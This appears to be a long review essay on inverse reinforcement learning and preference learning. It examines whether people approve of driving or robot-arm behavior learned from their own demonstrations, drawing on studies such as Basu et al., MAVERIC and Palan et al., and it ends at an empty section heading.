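# Do people endorse behavior optimized under rewards inferred from their own demonstrations?

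## What is being tested when people judge a robot that learned from them?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person is trying to achieve from a record of how they act. Engineers usually write a reward function, a rule that scores behavior, and a planning program searches for the behavior with the highest score. For many everyday tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gives driving as an example, because a driver balances several aims and it is hard to state exactly how much each is worth relative to the others. With IRL, the person performs the task, the machine estimates a reward function that would explain the performance, and the planner searches for the behavior that scores highest under that estimate.

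Researchers have studied whether people approve of the behavior a robot learned from them by showing it to them and asking. The answers are easy to misread because studies differ in what they show people, which may be behavior optimized under an inferred reward or a recording of themselves. Studies also differ in whether people pursue their own goals or are assigned one. A questionnaire item about the robot may instead measure people's experience of teaching it.

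### From a demonstration to a judgment

A demonstration is a person's own performance of a task, recorded for a machine to learn from. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, had 15 people steer the arm of a Fetch, a mobile robot, from a keyboard. Each person taught the robot twice, once with five demonstrations alone and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 choices between trajectories. (A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish.)

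The learner first reduces each trajectory to a few measured features. For the Fetch these were the gripper's average distance to its target, its average height above the table and its average distance from a box that stood in the way. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖΦₖ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, Φ₁(ξ) is the value of the first feature over that trajectory, and w₁ is the weight the person puts on that feature. The engineers pick the features beforehand, which keeps the problem small because the learner has to estimate only the weights. But the learner can't give a separate weight to anything the engineers left out, however much the person cares about it.

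People fumble, above all when they move a seven-jointed arm with a keyboard, so the learner cannot treat a demonstration as the best trajectory the person could imagine. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β·R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β·R(ξ′))

The sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the person could have produced. The parameter β represents the person's reliability. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the model concentrates its probability on the best trajectory. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier work typically fixed β at a convenient value or left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1. The paper shows that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, because the learner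 then treats the person's mistakes as preferences.

Bayes' rule turns the demonstrations into a belief about the weights:

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(ξ₁ | w) · … · P(ξₙ | w)

The learner starts with a prior belief P(w) about the reward weights, multiplies it by the probability that each candidate set of weights assigns to what the person did, and rescales the products to sum to one. Ramachandran and Amir framed the problem this way in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Ziebart, Maas and colleagues built a probabilistic model of demonstrated behavior from the principle of maximum entropy in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). A distribution over candidate rewards suits the problem better than a single answer because several rewards can explain the same behavior, as Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

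However, a planner needs one reward to optimize. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) takes the most probable reward and computes the best behavior under it. Palan and colleagues trained a simulated robot on the learned reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then ran three of the resulting trajectories on the physical robot in front of the person who had taught it. The person judges the robot's behavior only at this last step.

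### A driver who becomes a passenger

A small invented case shows how every step can go right and the person can still want something else. A car follows another at a time gap of h seconds, which is the distance between them divided by the speed of the car behind. A long gap wastes time and a short one is dangerous, so let the cost of a gap be

a·h + b/h

where a is the weight on delay and b the weight on danger. Reward is this cost with its sign reversed. The cost is lowest where its slope, a − b/h², equals zero, which makes the best gap √(b/a). If a driver keeps 1.0 s, and 1.0 s is her best gap, then b/a = 1. (Her driving fixes only the ratio: a = b = 1 and a = b = 10 give the same best gap.) A planner that optimizes this reward will keep 1.0 s as well.

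Now the same woman rides as a passenger, and closeness bothers her more, so b is 2.25 while a is still 1. Her best gap is √2.25, or 1.5 s. The 1.0 s gap has a penalty of 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, and the 1.5 s gap has a penalty of 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.0. If she chooses between them with β = 4, the Boltzmann formula gives the longer gap a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−4 × 0.25)), about 73%. The shift in weights is an assumption, but it has some support. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found that people tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own.

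More demonstrations would not help the learner here. Suppose it starts with equal odds on b = 1 and b = 2.25, and models each stretch of driving as a choice between the two gaps, again with β = 4. A driver with b = 1 would pick 1.0 s about 66% of the time, and a driver with b = 2.25 about 27%. One observation of a 1.0 s gap raises the probability of b = 1 from 50% to 71%, and five raise it to about 99%. That conclusion is correct about her as a driver, but nothing she does while driving will reveal the passenger's weights.

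The example also shows that a single answer proves little. She would pick the 1.0 s car about 27% of the time, and a study that asked her only once would then record an endorsement of the inferred reward. If the researchers showed her only the 1.0 s car and asked her to rate it out of seven, she might well rate it highly even though she would prefer another car, because its penalty for her is 3.25, close to the 3.0 that is possible.

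### Replay, imitation and optimized behavior

In Basu and colleagues' study, people judged replays of their own recorded demonstrations, not behavior optimized under an inferred reward. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated track and, in a later session, rode as passengers in cars with four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. Pilot participants had recognized their own driving by the jerks that the oversensitive steering and stiff brakes produced, so the researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order of the tasks and smoothed out sideways wobble on the expressway. The smoothing did not change the distances between cars.

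If someone dislikes a replay, the cause cannot be a poor list of features, a wrong β or a planner that exploited a loophole, because the study used no feature list, β or planner. But a replay cannot show how inferred weights would lead a car to behave on a road where the person never drove. The study used the other participant's drive as a yoked control, a condition in which someone judges behavior that came from another person's demonstrations. Without this control, a good rating for a person's own style might mean only that the driving was competent.

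Imitation learning is a middle case between replaying a recording and inferring a reward. As Palan and colleagues describe it, it fits a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) directly to the demonstrations, without inferring a reward. The machine can act in new situations, but it has no inferred reward, so a person who approves of its behavior is not approving of one.

Optimized behavior is what a planner or learning algorithm does when it maximizes the inferred reward. It depends on every choice made along the way, including the features, β and the optimizer. It may leave out the person's slips, which is its appeal, but it may also push one feature much further than the person ever did. Palan and colleagues rearranged the scene between teaching and testing so that the robot had to apply its weights to a layout the demonstrations had not covered. This is a fairer test of a reward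 than retracing a familiar path, but it makes a bad rating harder to interpret because the problem could come from any step.

In steady traffic, all three methods would keep a 1.0 s gap, so the driver above could not tell them apart. The methods would behave differently when something new happened on the road.

### Whose goal the behavior serves

Palan and colleagues told participants what to want: bring the gripper as close as possible to the target, avoid the block, and keep the arm low. When a participant in such a study agrees that the robot did what they wanted, they are saying that it did what the experimenters asked them to want. Basu and colleagues instead told people to drive as they would on real roads and to treat speed limits as they usually do, so only this second kind of study concerns a person's own reward.

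Some designs fall in between. Trinh and colleagues gave some participants a randomly generated reward function and had others design one. In one of their studies, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, asked people to rank features, described in plain language, before teaching began, to encourage them to be consistent. The preferences were the participants' own, but the ranking exercise may have made those preferences more consistent.

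Experimenters have a good reason to assign goals, which is that they can then keep score. If they know the true reward they can compute regret, the amount of reward lost by following the learned behavior in place of the best one. Trinh and colleagues normalize it:

regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

Each V is an expected total reward under the true reward function, so 0 means that the robot does as well as possible and 1 that it does no better than random action. Jonnavittula and Losey, in *I Know What You Meant* (2020), could report reward error and regret alongside their survey because they had set the tasks themselves. Because Ghosal and colleagues also knew the rewards, they could measure β. Seven people gave demonstrations and comparisons for five assigned reward functions, and the researchers estimated each person's reliability from four of these before testing on the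 fifth. The participants compared trajectories almost perfectly, but their demonstrations, given through deliberately slippery controls, were less reliable. Ghosal and colleagues concede that the method assumes one can "incept" a reward function into somebody's head. Trinh and colleagues have some evidence that people don't always follow an assigned reward. In their study, 14% of demonstrations in a grid-world task and 8% in a driving task were suboptimal, and they note that people strayed even from rewards they had specified themselves.

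There is no such score for a person's own goal, because the true reward, including the weight a passenger puts on a close gap, is not recorded anywhere outside the person. Bıyık and colleagues measure the angle between the true and learned weights only with simulated people, whose weights the researchers chose; with real people they use surveys. Trinh and colleagues have the robot estimate its own regret. It samples rewards from its posterior belief, computes the regret under each, and stops asking for demonstrations once a high-confidence upper bound on regret falls below a threshold. This works if the belief gives the true reward meaningful probability. In the driving example, the estimated regret would be reassuringly low after a few demonstrations, because by then the belief puts nearly all the probability on the driver's weights and almost none on the passenger's.

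So the person has to look at the result. Trinh and colleagues had their 11 participants rate, from 1 to 5, how well the behavior matched both the demonstrations and the intended reward. That item combines two standards, and the passenger with her 1.5 s gap would have had to give a different answer for each.

### What each measure asks

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a useful way to compare the measures. They treat each signal from a person as a Boltzmann-rational choice from a set of options. A person giving a demonstration chooses from all the trajectories they could have performed, while a person making a comparison chooses from the two they are shown. Only the sum in the formula's denominator differs between the two cases.

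A forced choice ranks only the options that researchers show people. Palan and colleagues asked which of two robots accomplished the task better, and a person could choose one without wanting to use it. Bıyık and colleagues showed people two optimized trajectories and asked how strongly they agreed that the first fitted their preferences better, so the ratings were also comparative.

An ordinary Likert rating, where people mark their agreement with a statement on a five- or seven-point scale, gives them no second option to compare with the robot's behavior, so they have to use their own standard. Jeon and colleagues model simple praise and blame as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. If ratings work similarly, people with low expectations of robots will approve of much of what they do. The wording of the questions also matters. Basu and colleagues asked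 separately about comfort, safety, preference for everyday use and similarity to the person's own driving, so they could distinguish whether people liked a driving style from whether they thought it was their own.

Other items concern the teaching process. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) used one scale for how easily people could get the robot to do what they wanted and another for how much it seemed to adapt to them, followed by a ranking of three algorithms. A robot can visibly adapt and still behave in a way its teacher dislikes. Willingness to use a system again combines judgments of the robot's behavior with judgments of the teaching process, including the controls and the waiting. Several of Palan and colleagues' participants complained that the robot needed about 45 seconds to prepare each question, a delay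 that had no bearing on how well it moved afterwards.

Researchers can infer people's judgments of a robot from their interventions, without a questionnaire. When someone pushes a robot's arm aside, Jeon and colleagues treat the push as a choice among all the pushes the person could have given, and extend the change smoothly along the rest of the trajectory. When someone switches the robot off, the choice is between halting now and letting it carry out the rest of its plan. Ghosal and colleagues' model of the stop button assumes that the person can see the planned trajectory in advance, which people beside a real robot often cannot. Under the same model, leaving the robot alone also counts as a choice in favor of its plan. But a person may leave it alone because they approve, because they were looking elsewhere, or because the fault was too small to be worth intervening.

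## Do drivers want a car that drives as they do?

Researchers who used IRL to teach cars a driving style mostly assumed that people want to be driven the way they drive. Basu and colleagues find this assumption in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper and in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), in which Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard learn a cost function from a person's driving and use it to control the car. The assumption is natural, since passengers who tell a driver to brake are usually asking for what they would have done at the wheel.

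Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *STAGE*, still assume that people who choose automated driving would expect its style to resemble their own habits closely. They told drivers to vary their style, trained the system to imitate them, and gave the user a slider from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive). A scoring rule defines aggressiveness as increasing with speed, throttle, closeness to the nearest vehicle and deviation from the lane line. Liu and colleagues tested the system in simulation without asking passengers how they liked the ride, so they did not test their assumption about what users expect. The slider makes that assumption matter less, because passengers who want a style other than their own can change the setting. Liu and colleagues also concede that the same setting may feel more aggressive in some traffic than in others, so a driver might have to keep adjusting it.

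### Passengers in a replay of their own driving

Basu and colleagues tested the assumption with disguised replays. Participants had driven 14 traffic situations in the first session. The second session reused six of these, combined into four test tasks: changing lanes around a slowing car, doing the same while a fast car came up in the next lane, turning left after a stop at a light, and turning right on green. Participants rode through every task in all four styles and rated each ride on seven-point scales. The researchers treated the style a participant rated highest for everyday use as the one that participant preferred.

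The researchers scored every driving style for defensiveness so they could tell whether the style a person preferred was gentler than their own. For each task, they measured features such as the distance to the car ahead, the time gap during a lane change, the point where braking began and the highest speed in a turn. They normalized each feature across participants, reversed the sign where a lower number meant gentler driving, and averaged the results. Thirteen of the 15 participants had overall scores between those of the aggressive and defensive reference cars.

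On this scale, participants preferred driving that was more defensive than their own. A matched-pairs t-test, which compares each person's own score with the score of the style they preferred, gave p = .0121. If people had no preference for more defensive driving, a difference this large would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task, which implies that the other six ranked their own style first or joint first on every task. That does not fit well with the paper's blunter claim that users "do not actually want the car to drive like they drive".

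Participants also rated how similar each ride was to their own driving. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of .86 with that of the style they preferred, but only .40 with that of their actual style. One passenger, watching a replay of their own lane change, said the car had left a lot of room, "more than I would have probably".

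Basu and colleagues describe the .40 as little correlation, which slightly understates it. Squaring the two correlations gives the share of variation that each pair of scores has in common. This is about 16% for actual and supposed own style, a weak link but still a link, and 74% for supposed own and preferred style. A passenger guessing at random among four styles would be wrong 75% of the time, so these passengers recognized their own style somewhat better than chance.

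The .86 may mean that people want a car that drives as they believe they drive, which is the researchers' interpretation, or that people decide which ride they like and then assume they drive that way themselves. Participants rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so it is hard to tell which judgment influenced the other. Either way, a recording of how somebody drives is a poorer guide to the ride they want than their own idea of how they drive.

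### How firm is the preference for gentler driving?

Participants' preference for a less aggressive style than their own was statistically significant in only two of the four tasks, the lane change with a fast car approaching and the left turn. In the plain lane change, participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. The task significantly affected the gap between own and preferred style in a separate test (p = .0101), so a single rule such as "copy the driver, then leave a bit more room" would have failed in at least one task.

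The cars on offer explain part of the reversal. In the plain lane change, the aggressive car had a defensiveness score of −0.77 and the defensive car −0.22. Because the features were normalized across participants, the average participant should score about zero, so even the "defensive" car drove this task more aggressively than the average participant. Several participants had left more room than any car they could choose, but still preferred the defensive car to their own replay.

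In the lane change with fast traffic, the problem was the opposite. The defensive car scored 1.33, well beyond most participants, and only the other participant's drive could fall between it and a person's own style. The invented passenger from earlier wants a gap of 1.5 s but leaves 1.0 s when she drives. If she is offered only 1.0 s and 2.0 s, the penalties are 3.25 and 2 + 2.25/2 = 3.125, so she chooses 2.0 s. A researcher would record that she prefers a gap twice as long as her own, when she wants one only 50% longer. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they learned only which of a few options people liked best.

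The main test also has about 60 data points from only 15 people, because the researchers counted each person once per task and counted a tie for first place as more than one preference. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so treating them as independent can make the p-value too small. As a rough estimate, if a person's four answers varied independently, averaging them into one difference per person would leave the t statistic near 2.6, with a p of about .02. If each person in effect gave the same answer four times, t would fall to about 1.3 and p would rise to about .22. The correct p-value is probably between these two, since preferences did change from task to task.

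The simulator raises a more interesting concern than the sample size. It consisted of a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals, and it did not move. Participants most often rated its closeness to their daily driving at +1 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the researchers noticed that people with a year or less of driving experience could not use it properly. Without feeling the push of acceleration, people may have driven harder than they do on the road. If so, their replays were more aggressive than their real driving, and participants who preferred a gentler style and called it their own might have been right about how they normally drive. This could explain both the preference for defensive driving and some of the participants' failure to recognize their own replays.

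These doubts don't reverse the result. In some situations, the 15 students still showed a moderate tendency to prefer a gentler ride than the one they gave themselves. The study also tested replays rather than a car that optimized an inferred reward. Such a car might have pleased the students more, but if it had estimated their trade-offs correctly, it would have kept the short gaps they demonstrated.

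### Imitating a driver and then turning the dial

Later, *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) gave people a car that had learned from them. The study trained a neural network on 30 people's driving and tested it with 24 others, 12 from inside the organization and 12 from the general public. It used a simulator on a platform that moves in six directions, so passengers felt the car accelerate and turn. Drivers traveled in light traffic on a highway with two lanes in their direction, and chose their speed, their distance from the car ahead and when to overtake.

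The network summarizes each driver in an embedding of three numbers. It uses the embedding and the surrounding traffic to predict the driver's speed, following distance and lane changes, and conventional controllers carry out those predictions within safety limits. One part of the network also learns to predict from the embedding how the driver scored on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. The researchers use this to find the direction to move the three numbers for a more aggressive or more cautious version of the same driver.

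Every test participant first drove the highway, and the researchers fitted an embedding to that drive. The participant then rode in four cars. Mimic used the participant's own embedding. Aggressive and Cautious shifted it by the equivalent of 15 points on the questionnaire, which runs from 11 to 55. Perpendicular kept the level of aggression but changed other habits, such as the smallest distance to the car ahead. The imitation matched participants' speed with 93.6% accuracy and their time gap with 80.2%. Participants rated Cautious as less aggressive than Mimic and Aggressive as more aggressive.

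More than a quarter of participants preferred the cautious car, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. Fifteen of the 24 rated Cautious at least as competent as Mimic, and nine found Aggressive more comfortable than Mimic. Correcting everyone's demonstrations toward caution would therefore suit people who want a car that drives more gently than they do, but it would serve those who want a livelier car worse than simply copying their driving.

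Schrum and colleagues looked for traits that predict which driving style a person prefers. More conscientious participants rated the cautious car above the copy of their own driving on competence, intelligence, comfort and trust, with a correlation as strong as .71 for competence. The researchers also report that these participants rated the cautious car above the aggressive one on all four measures, but the correlations they list compare the aggressive car with the copy. In those correlations, discomfort with the copy relative to the aggressive car rose with conscientiousness. Conscientiousness may therefore have been associated with disliking the copy as much as with wanting caution. Participants who were more open to experience found the aggressive car more comfortable, and self-described fast drivers rated it as more intelligent, competent and trustworthy than the copy.

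The conscientiousness result is the most solid of these. Five personality traits, four ratings and two comparisons between cars make 40 possible correlations, and two would be expected to pass the usual significance threshold by chance. All eight correlations involving conscientiousness passed, but they are not eight independent confirmations, because ratings of the same car tend to rise and fall together. One correlation involving openness passed. Schrum and colleagues call the whole analysis exploratory and claim no causal relationship.

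They also tested whether people prefer a car they see as similar to themselves. Across 96 ratings, perceived similarity correlated at .34 with the car's apparent intelligence, .27 with its competence and .16 with trust. These are far below Basu and colleagues' .86, though the two studies correlated different variables. The trust figure deserves little weight because its reported p-value is .001, while a correlation of .16 over that many ratings would normally give a p-value of about .12.

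The *MAVERIC* cars imitated each participant's driving, with adjustable aggressiveness. Like the replays in Basu and colleagues' study, they did not optimize an inferred reward. Unlike a replay, the imitation was inexact, so a participant who rated Mimic poorly may have disliked either their own style or the network's error of about a fifth in their time gap. All four cars also started from the participant's own embedding. No one rode in a car that had learned from someone else, a control that Basu and colleagues included, so participants might have rated any competent, moderately aggressive car as highly as Mimic.

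### Evidence that people do prefer their own style

Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) found more support for the assumption that drivers want a car that drives as they do. In *Should my car drive as I do?*, they recorded people overtaking on a simulated highway, sorted the maneuvers into four typical styles, and had the same people return to ride in an automated car. Most preferred their own style or a similar one, but some preferred a different one. Every participant disliked styles with small safety margins and high acceleration.

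*Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner and Griesche, 2017) gives a fuller account of what appear to be the same experiments. About 40 people drove at 120 km/h in a moving simulator and overtook slower cars 25 times in each of three situations: with the left lane free, with a car approaching in it at 140 km/h, and with one approaching at 160 km/h. The researchers picked one maneuver from each set of 25 to represent the driver. Some months later, 35 of the drivers returned and watched groups of three overtakes, drawn from the four typical styles and their own. They named the best and the worst in each group.

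People rated their own style positively in all three situations, though more strongly in some than in others. In each situation, the typical style with more sideways acceleration and less distance to other cars was rated significantly lower than the rest. Drivers who drove this way themselves preferred an automated car that did not. For these drivers, the German results agree with those of Basu and colleagues.

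Käthner and Griesche also asked whether a person's driving predicts the style they will prefer, even when the two differ. They scored each style as the number of times people called it best minus the number of times they called it worst, divided by the number of ratings, so that 1 means always best and −1 always worst. Giving everybody the most popular style scored 0.41 with the left lane free and 0.23 in each of the other two situations. Choosing a style for each person with a function that predicted preference from manual driving scored 0.48, 0.40 and 0.48. The gain was small with the left lane free and large when a fast car was coming. If the same 35 people supplied the choices for both building and testing the function, these gains are overestimates. Even so, the approach suggests that demonstrations can be useful even if people don't want a car that drives as they do. The learner treats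 a person's driving as evidence of what they like as a passenger, and learns the relation between the two from people who have supplied both.

Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, also conclude that matching a car's driving style to the driver's could raise trust and acceptance, though they warn that an aggressive car would need careful design for safety. They classed drivers by questionnaire, left out the moderate ones, and assigned each of 32 aggressive or defensive drivers to ride in one of two preset cars. The aggressive car averaged about 52 mph on a road with a 45 mph limit, and the defensive car kept to the limit. When a car ahead became a hazard, the time to collision fell to 2.5 s in the aggressive car and 4.5 s in the defensive car. Trust, acceptance and the number of times people took over the controls all depended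 on the combination of driver and car.

The participants never rode in a car that copied their own driving, and each rode in only one style, so nobody compared the two cars. The statistical interaction means that aggressive and defensive drivers reacted differently to the two cars. This could happen even if both groups preferred the defensive car, as long as aggressive drivers preferred it by less.

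*The exploration of autonomous vehicle driving styles* (Yusof, Karjanto and colleagues, 2016) supports the other side with an experiment on real roads. It simulated automation with a specially equipped car in a Wizard of Oz design, where a person secretly or openly plays the part of the machine. The experiment compared a defensive style, an assertive one and one modeled on light rail, each with different acceleration forces. People preferred the defensive style, and the researchers concluded that assertive drivers may not want an automated car to share their style. Passengers felt real acceleration, so the motionless simulator used by Basu and colleagues can't fully explain the preference for gentle driving. But the styles were preset, so the experiment is more relevant to broad types of driver than to anyone's individual driving.

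### Can the methods explain the disagreement?

*The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust* (2023) reported that studies of matching a car's driving style to its driver's had reached different conclusions. The studies differ so much in design that their results would probably have differed somewhat even if all the participants had wanted the same thing.

| Study | Evidence of a driver's own style | What the driver rode in | Outcome |
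|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | One recorded drive | Own replay, another person's, and two reference styles | Gentler than own, in two tasks of four |
| Schrum and colleagues | One recorded drive, plus questionnaires | Imitation of own style and three altered versions | Split in both directions |
| Käthner and Griesche | 25 recorded overtakes per situation | Own representative overtake and four typical styles | Majority for own or similar |
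| Ma and Zhang | Questionnaire | One preset car | More trust with a matching style |
| Yusof and colleagues | Grouping into assertive and defensive | Three preset styles on real roads | Defensive |

The studies differ partly in what they count as a person's own style. Ma and Zhang used drivers' reports about themselves, and in Basu and colleagues' data, people's preferences went with the style they believed was theirs. The two findings may therefore be compatible, since people who think of themselves as assertive may like an assertive car regardless of how they actually drive. The self-described fast drivers in *MAVERIC*, who thought better of the aggressive car than of the one imitating them, also fit this explanation. Ma and Zhang's results fit it less well, because their drivers reported how often they do specific things, such as overtaking a slow driver on the inside, and not how they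 see themselves in general.

Self-report cannot explain the German result, because those drivers judged their own recorded maneuvers. Two other features of the design may help explain it. The German researchers could choose from 25 attempts to show each person a typical overtake, while Basu and colleagues had only one drive per person, including anything that went wrong in it. The German researchers also counted a preference for a similar style as a match, which is a broad category when there are only four typical styles. A driver who wanted slightly more room than they leave when driving could count as preferring a similar style in Germany, but a different, more defensive one in California.

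Which drivers take part may matter more than either. The German participants, Yusof and colleagues' passengers and most of Basu and colleagues' all reacted badly to tight gaps and hard acceleration. People who drive gently will seem to want a car that drives as they do, because a copy of their driving gives them a gentle ride, which a copy of a hard driver would not. A sample with many gentle drivers would then produce a majority for matching, and one with many hard drivers a majority against it, even if both groups wanted the same ride. Some participants in *MAVERIC* don't fit this account, because they preferred a car more aggressive than the copy of their own driving. They rode in light traffic, with a free lane beside them most of the time, where an aggressive car overtakes more and has less reason to follow closely.

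On balance, the evidence supports a limited version of the assumption that drivers want a car that drives as they do. A person's driving is some guide to the ride they want, and many people would accept a car that copied them. It is the least reliable guide for drivers who leave small margins, and a car that copied those drivers would also be the most dangerous.

### Newer systems and their judges

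Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) note in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* that people who can adjust an automated car's driving style settle on stable preferences, but that it remains unclear whether those preferences match how they drive by hand.

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) appears to address this question. The researchers recorded 30 people driving 20 scenarios in a simulator and collected a written profile of each person's background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. One network converts each profile into an embedding, and is trained to make it similar to a summary of that person's driving and different from summaries of other people's. A large driving model then takes the embedding as input, along with the camera image, the route and any conversational instruction, such as "I'm in a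 rush".

The researchers fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning, so this study has a reward and an optimizer, which the replay and *MAVERIC* studies lacked. But they wrote the reward for matching a driver themselves. It measures how similar the model's action is to the action the driver took, or to a scaled version of that action when the model is given someone else's profile. This makes the driver's own behavior correct by definition, whereas IRL would try to infer what the driver was aiming for. For instructions about style, the researchers used a different reward, a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort. A language model proposed the weights and experts revised them.

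To see whether the result suited individual drivers, Wang and colleagues asked ten evaluators to compare each driver's recorded trips with the model's driving for that person and rate the similarity from 1 to 10. They do not say whether any of the evaluators were also drivers in the study. For the four drivers in the main comparison, two of whom the model had not seen in training, the average ratings were 8.7, 8.3, 7.8 and 8.0. A competing method based on speed and comfort preferences derived from each driver's data received between 3.5 and 6.2. The researchers also grouped all the drivers into clusters by their recorded driving. The model's trips for the same four people fell into the right cluster on 83% to 92% of test routes.

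This is good evidence of resemblance, but it is not evidence that the drivers would want to ride in the car. Outside evaluators who can watch the recordings may judge resemblance better than the drivers themselves, given how badly Basu and colleagues' participants did at recognizing their own driving. In a second exercise, five evaluators watched short clips and scored how well the car followed an instruction to drive conservatively, neutrally or aggressively, along with its efficiency, comfort and apparent safety. These scores cover quality as well as resemblance, but the standard is still an instruction the researchers supplied. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their user studies show alignment with individual preferences. That conclusion holds only if drivers want, as passengers, the same driving they did at the wheel, which is the assumption Basu and colleagues had set out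 to test.

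## Do people approve of what household and assistive robots learn from their demonstrations?

Palan and colleagues tested a Fetch robot arm that optimized a reward inferred from each participant's own demonstrations. Six of the 15 participants had some experience in robotics. In the driving studies, by contrast, no passengers rode in a car that optimized a reward inferred from their own driving.

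Each person taught the robot once with IRL, using five demonstrations, and once with DemPref, the researchers' method, which combines one demonstration with 15 choices between trajectories. The same algorithm optimized both rewards, so any consistent difference in behavior came from the rewards. The researchers chose these amounts of teaching because they brought the two systems about equally close to the true reward with a simulated teacher, but the results differed greatly with real teachers.

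### An arm that kept away from its target

In a study by Palan and colleagues, participants thought the robot trained with DemPref had accomplished the task better (p = .0201), and they preferred DemPref for training a robot on a similar task (also p = .0201). If every participant chose one of the two systems, a 12-to-3 split would give exactly this p-value in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test that the researchers used. The test relies on an approximation in small samples, and an exact calculation for that split gives about .035. Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = .297), so they probably preferred it for how the robot behaved after training.

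In many cases the IRL robot did not try to reach for the target. Palan and colleagues found that IRL had often put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one of the two test scenes, the block was closer to the robot than during teaching, so under the inferred reward, the penalty for going near the block outweighed the gain from reaching the target.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that in the teaching scene, reaching for the target brings the gripper on average 40 cm closer to the target and 10 cm closer to the block. Let w₁ be the weight on closeness to the target and w₂ the weight on distance from the block. The robot will reach if 40·w₁ is greater than 10·w₂, which means w₂ must be less than four times w₁. In the test scene, the same reach still brings the gripper 40 cm closer to the target but now 25 cm closer to the block, so the robot will reach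 only if w₂ is less than 1.6 times w₁. If the learner sets w₂ to twice w₁, the robot will reach for the target in the teaching scene but stay where it is in the test scene.

Demonstrations in the teaching scene do little to correct this mistake, because people with a true ratio of 1 and people with a true ratio of 2 would both reach for the target. A skilled demonstrator might show the difference by how much room they left around the block. But several of these participants said they had trouble controlling the arm, and one complained of not being "kinetically gifted", so a wide detour could be either deliberate caution or a slip.

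A choice between two trajectories can distinguish the two ratios. Suppose one trajectory brings the gripper 20 cm closer to the target than the other does, but also 15 cm closer to the block. Someone with a ratio below 1.33 will prefer it, while someone with a ratio of 2 will not. This may be why the problem affected DemPref much less. Palan and colleagues suggest that learning from preferences may cope better with poor features and a lack of variety in training, but say they did not test this rigorously. They also expect that better features and more varied teaching scenes would have prevented IRL's failure.

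Giving more demonstrations in the same scene might not have helped. When the researchers simulated this task, DemPref learned worse starting from three demonstrations than from one. They attribute this to the low quality of the demonstrations, since the task is hard to demonstrate. Several poor demonstrations can make the learner assign more probability to the wrong weights.

The participants mostly turned down behavior optimized under a reward inferred from their demonstrations alone, but they were judging it against a goal that the researchers had assigned. An arm that never approaches its target fails at that goal regardless of how people like robots to move. The result therefore shows that the inferred reward was wrong about the task, but not whether people want a robot to move the way they would move it. Because everyone had the same goal, a robot taught by a stranger could have served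 them just as well. A more useful addition would have been a robot whose reward the researchers wrote by hand to match their own instructions, because its ratings would have shown how much approval a correct reward can earn in this task.

Bıyık and colleagues report the same experiment, in which people gave demonstrations for an assigned goal, and add one in which people judged behavior against their own preferences. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated driving and tossing tasks, and the researchers inferred two rewards from each person's answers, one for each method of choosing the questions. Participants significantly preferred the trajectory optimized under the reward from the more informative questions (p < .05). They gave no demonstrations, however, and they judged simulated behavior because computing optimal trajectories for the Fetch robot would have taken too long.

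Studies from 2026 still assign participants their objectives. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people taught a robot to carry a mug of coffee after hearing that it should keep the mug upright, stay near the table, and keep away from people and electronics. Participants in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) saw a goal trajectory optimized for the true reward and corrected the robot toward it.

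Participants in *Asking Smarter Questions* compared a robot arm's motions in simulation because a physical arm carrying out arbitrary trajectories is unsafe without a safety filter, and with a filter it shows only acceptable behavior. People who approve of a filtered robot therefore have not seen everything the inferred reward would have led it to do.

### Paths drawn on a virtual floor

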